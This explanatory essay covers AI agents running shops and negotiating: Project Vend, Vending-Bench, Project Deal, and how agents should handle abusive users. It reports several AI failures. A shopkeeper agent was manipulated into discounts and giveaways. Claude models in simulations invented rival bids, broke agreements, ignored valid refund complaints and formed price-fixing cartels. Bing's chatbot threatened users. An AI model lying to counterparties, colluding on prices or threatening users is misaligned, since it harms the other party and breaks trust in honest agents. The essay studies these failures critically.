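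### A shopkeeper that kept giving discounts

In these games, the most an agent could lose was fixed in advance. In 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and Andon Labs, which tests AI systems, gave a version of Claude the much more open-ended job of running a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers through the messaging service Slack. Nearly all the customers were Anthropic employees.

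Employees talked the agent into issuing numerous discount codes, and many others then used the codes to get their own quotes reduced. It also gave some items away, including a tungsten cube. When somebody questioned a 25 percent staff discount in a shop where 99 percent of the customers were staff, the agent called this an excellent point. It announced that it would stop offering discount codes but resumed within days.

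Some of the shop's losses did not come from pressure. The steepest fall in its value came after the agent bought a lot of metal cubes and priced them below cost without doing any research. It also did not accept an offer of $100 for six cans of a soft drink that sold online for $15. The agent did refuse orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions on making harmful substances, but it seems not to have regarded a bad deal as a reason to refuse.

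Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models and better tools. The agent could always see what it had paid for its stock, and could collect payment before ordering. Its instructions required it to check prices and delivery times before giving a quote. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Anthropic counts the compulsory checks among the most effective changes, although it made several changes at once and the employees had also begun to tire of asking for deals.

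Adding a second AI agent as chief executive to approve or reject financial decisions worked less well. Discounts fell by about 80 percent and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The chief executive approved requests for leniency about eight times as often as it refused them.

Cutting discounts while giving more refunds can cost more than it saves. Suppose a shop sells $10 items and gives 100 discounts of 20 percent and 10 full refunds a month. Cutting the discounts by 80 percent saves $160, but tripling the refunds costs an extra $200. The manager ran on the same model as the shopkeeper, so it's not surprising that customers' stories worked on both.

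The agents were also easy to deceive. When staff voted on a name for the manager, one employee claimed, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for "Big Dawg". The shopkeeper believed this and, after further confusion, announced that an employee called Mihir was the new chief executive. Both agents were also ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January, until somebody told them that a 1958 US law bans such deals.

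Anthropic then let journalists at the Wall Street Journal try both versions of the shop. They talked the agent into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and all its stock, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026). This was a harder test than most shops would face, since the journalists were trying to make it fail. But a public shop would also attract people who try to exploit it, and some would share what worked.

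Anthropic suspects that many of the problems came from training the models to be helpful, which led them to do business like a friend who wants to be nice. Better instructions reduced the problem, but customers can try to argue an agent out of following instructions. The shop needed limits that hold whatever anybody says, like a car's safety limits. For example, a checkout system could reject any price below cost, even if a customer had deceived the agent. This would occasionally block a sensible clearance sale, but a person could approve it.

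The shop did have one such limit, which was that the agent could not pay suppliers and had to ask a person before buying anything. False claims are harder to guard against because they can be about anything. For the most important facts, such as who is in charge, the company could have the agent accept only an official record and ignore what customers tell it.

### Agents that bargain too hard

An agent that pursues only profit can fail in the opposite way. Andon Labs also runs a simulation in which a model manages a vending machine business. The current version lasts a simulated year and includes adversarial suppliers, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 finished a competitive version with a record average balance of $11,182, but that it also invented bids from suppliers, broke agreements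 with rival agents and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds.

Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports similar behavior by another Claude model. Claude Fable 5 falsely told a supplier that a competing distributor had quoted a lower price. In other simulated businesses, it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8, had dropped most of this conduct, apart from some price-fixing, and performed worse. Its greater honesty may be why, but *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* mentions another possible reason. At its highest effort setting, the model wrote about five times as much reasoning as its predecessor, so it had to condense its memory more than twice as often and could have lost track of useful details.

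If an agent invents a rival bid and the supplier calls the bluff, nobody gets hurt, but the supplier then has a reason to doubt every agent that runs on the same model, including honest ones. Under Anthropic's published constitution for its models (2026), a model that negotiates for somebody should be honest and considerate towards the other side, without representing the other side's interests. This is a sensible standard, and it allows an agent to withhold how much its client would pay but not to make up a competing offer.

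### Bargaining on somebody's behalf

Driving a hard bargain may not help much. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents bought and sold real belongings for 69 employees, who each had $100 to spend. The agents interviewed the employees first, then haggled with each other without consulting the employees again. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

Some employees told their agents to be nice to colleagues, and others told them to start with very low offers. Sellers who asked for aggressive tactics got about $6 more per item, but almost all of that came from the higher asking prices they had set beforehand. After accounting for asking prices, aggressive instructions made no statistically significant difference to the sale price or the chance of a sale. Buyers who asked for aggressive tactics didn't pay less either.

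The quality of the model mattered more. Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel, and in two of them it randomly gave some people a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price in the market was $12. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bicycle for $65 and Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38.

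The people with the weaker model didn't seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated their deals 4.06 on average, and people with the stronger model rated theirs 4.05. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one of the two mixed markets and Haiku in the other. Of these, 17 preferred the result they got with Opus and 11 preferred the result with Haiku, a split that could easily be chance.

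People exploited in this way may not notice, unlike a driver who sees another car push in at a junction. Companies therefore can't rely on complaints to discover that their agents are losing. They would have to compare prices, as Anthropic did.

The participants were colleagues trading spare belongings, and both sides used Claude, so the experiment provides little evidence of how an agent would fare against a stranger trying to cheat it. Aggressive instructions may also have had no effect because these particular models don't change their bargaining much when told to be tough. Anthropic doubts this, because the agents followed other instructions well. For example, one negotiated throughout as a down-on-his-luck cowboy, as its client had asked.

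### What guidelines say about abusive users

Some people talk to an agent only to insult it, rather than to get a better deal. The agent is in a much easier position than a robotaxi under attack, because insults do no physical damage and it can end the conversation.

In August 2025 Anthropic gave two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the ability to end conversations in its consumer chat apps. The models were to do this only as a last resort, after repeated attempts to redirect an abusive user had failed, or when a user asked them to, and never when somebody might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. Anthropic introduced the feature mainly to protect the models' own welfare. It was highly uncertain whether models have any welfare, but thought a precaution with little downside was worthwhile.

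The company's constitution also lets its models openly set boundaries in response to insults, malice or sustained abuse. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), models should not abuse or harass people, including the user, unless the user asks for such treatment for their own purposes, for example to practise a difficult conversation.

Ending a conversation is a mild response in Anthropic's apps, where the user can start a new one immediately. It hardly works as a punishment, which is probably right for a general chatbot, since it has no need to punish anybody. Ending a customer service chat could do more harm, because the chat may be the only way to get a refund. A company that lets its agent end chats should offer another way to complain, such as an email address that a person reads.

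People may also use abuse to gain an advantage. Suppose a customer swears at an agent and says that a £40 parcel never arrived. If the parcel is recorded as lost, the agent should refund the £40 however rude the customer is, because the customer is owed the money. If it is recorded as delivered, the agent should refuse the refund despite the swearing, because paying people to calm down rewards anger.

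### Whether an agent should ever answer in kind

UNESCO's *I'd Blush If I Could* (2019) took its title from a reply that Apple's Siri used to give to a sexual insult. The report argued that when assistants with female voices respond submissively to abuse, they reinforce the idea that women should put up with it. If that is right, an agent that tolerates any abuse could do harm beyond the conversation.

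This is a good argument for objecting to abuse, but a weaker one for returning it. In *Empathy Is All You Need*, Chin, Molefi and Yi (2020) asked 98 people to verbally abuse three voice agents. One avoided the subject, one responded with empathy and one retaliated. Participants felt less angry and more guilty with the empathetic agent than with either of the others. Guilt may matter because Karpus and colleagues found that Americans felt less guilt about exploiting an AI. But the researchers had asked participants to be abusive, and they measured participants' feelings, not whether they would do it again.

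Retaliating can also encourage people to provoke an agent. In February 2023 Microsoft's new Bing chatbot argued with users and threatened some who provoked it. The exchanges spread widely online, which gave others a reason to try to provoke threats themselves. Within days Microsoft limited conversations to five turns. Some of the children who mistreated robots in Japan were also curious about how the robot would react, and a dull reply gives such people less to enjoy.

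An agent will also sometimes mistake a joke, a quotation or a bad translation for an insult. If it has only asked the person to stop, it can apologise and carry on, but if it has insulted them in return, the company has abused a customer who did nothing wrong.

An agent can be firm without being insulting. It could tell the customer with the missing parcel that it will look into the refund but will end the chat if the insults continue. If they continue, it should end the chat, because following through on a warning only half the time encourages people to test it.
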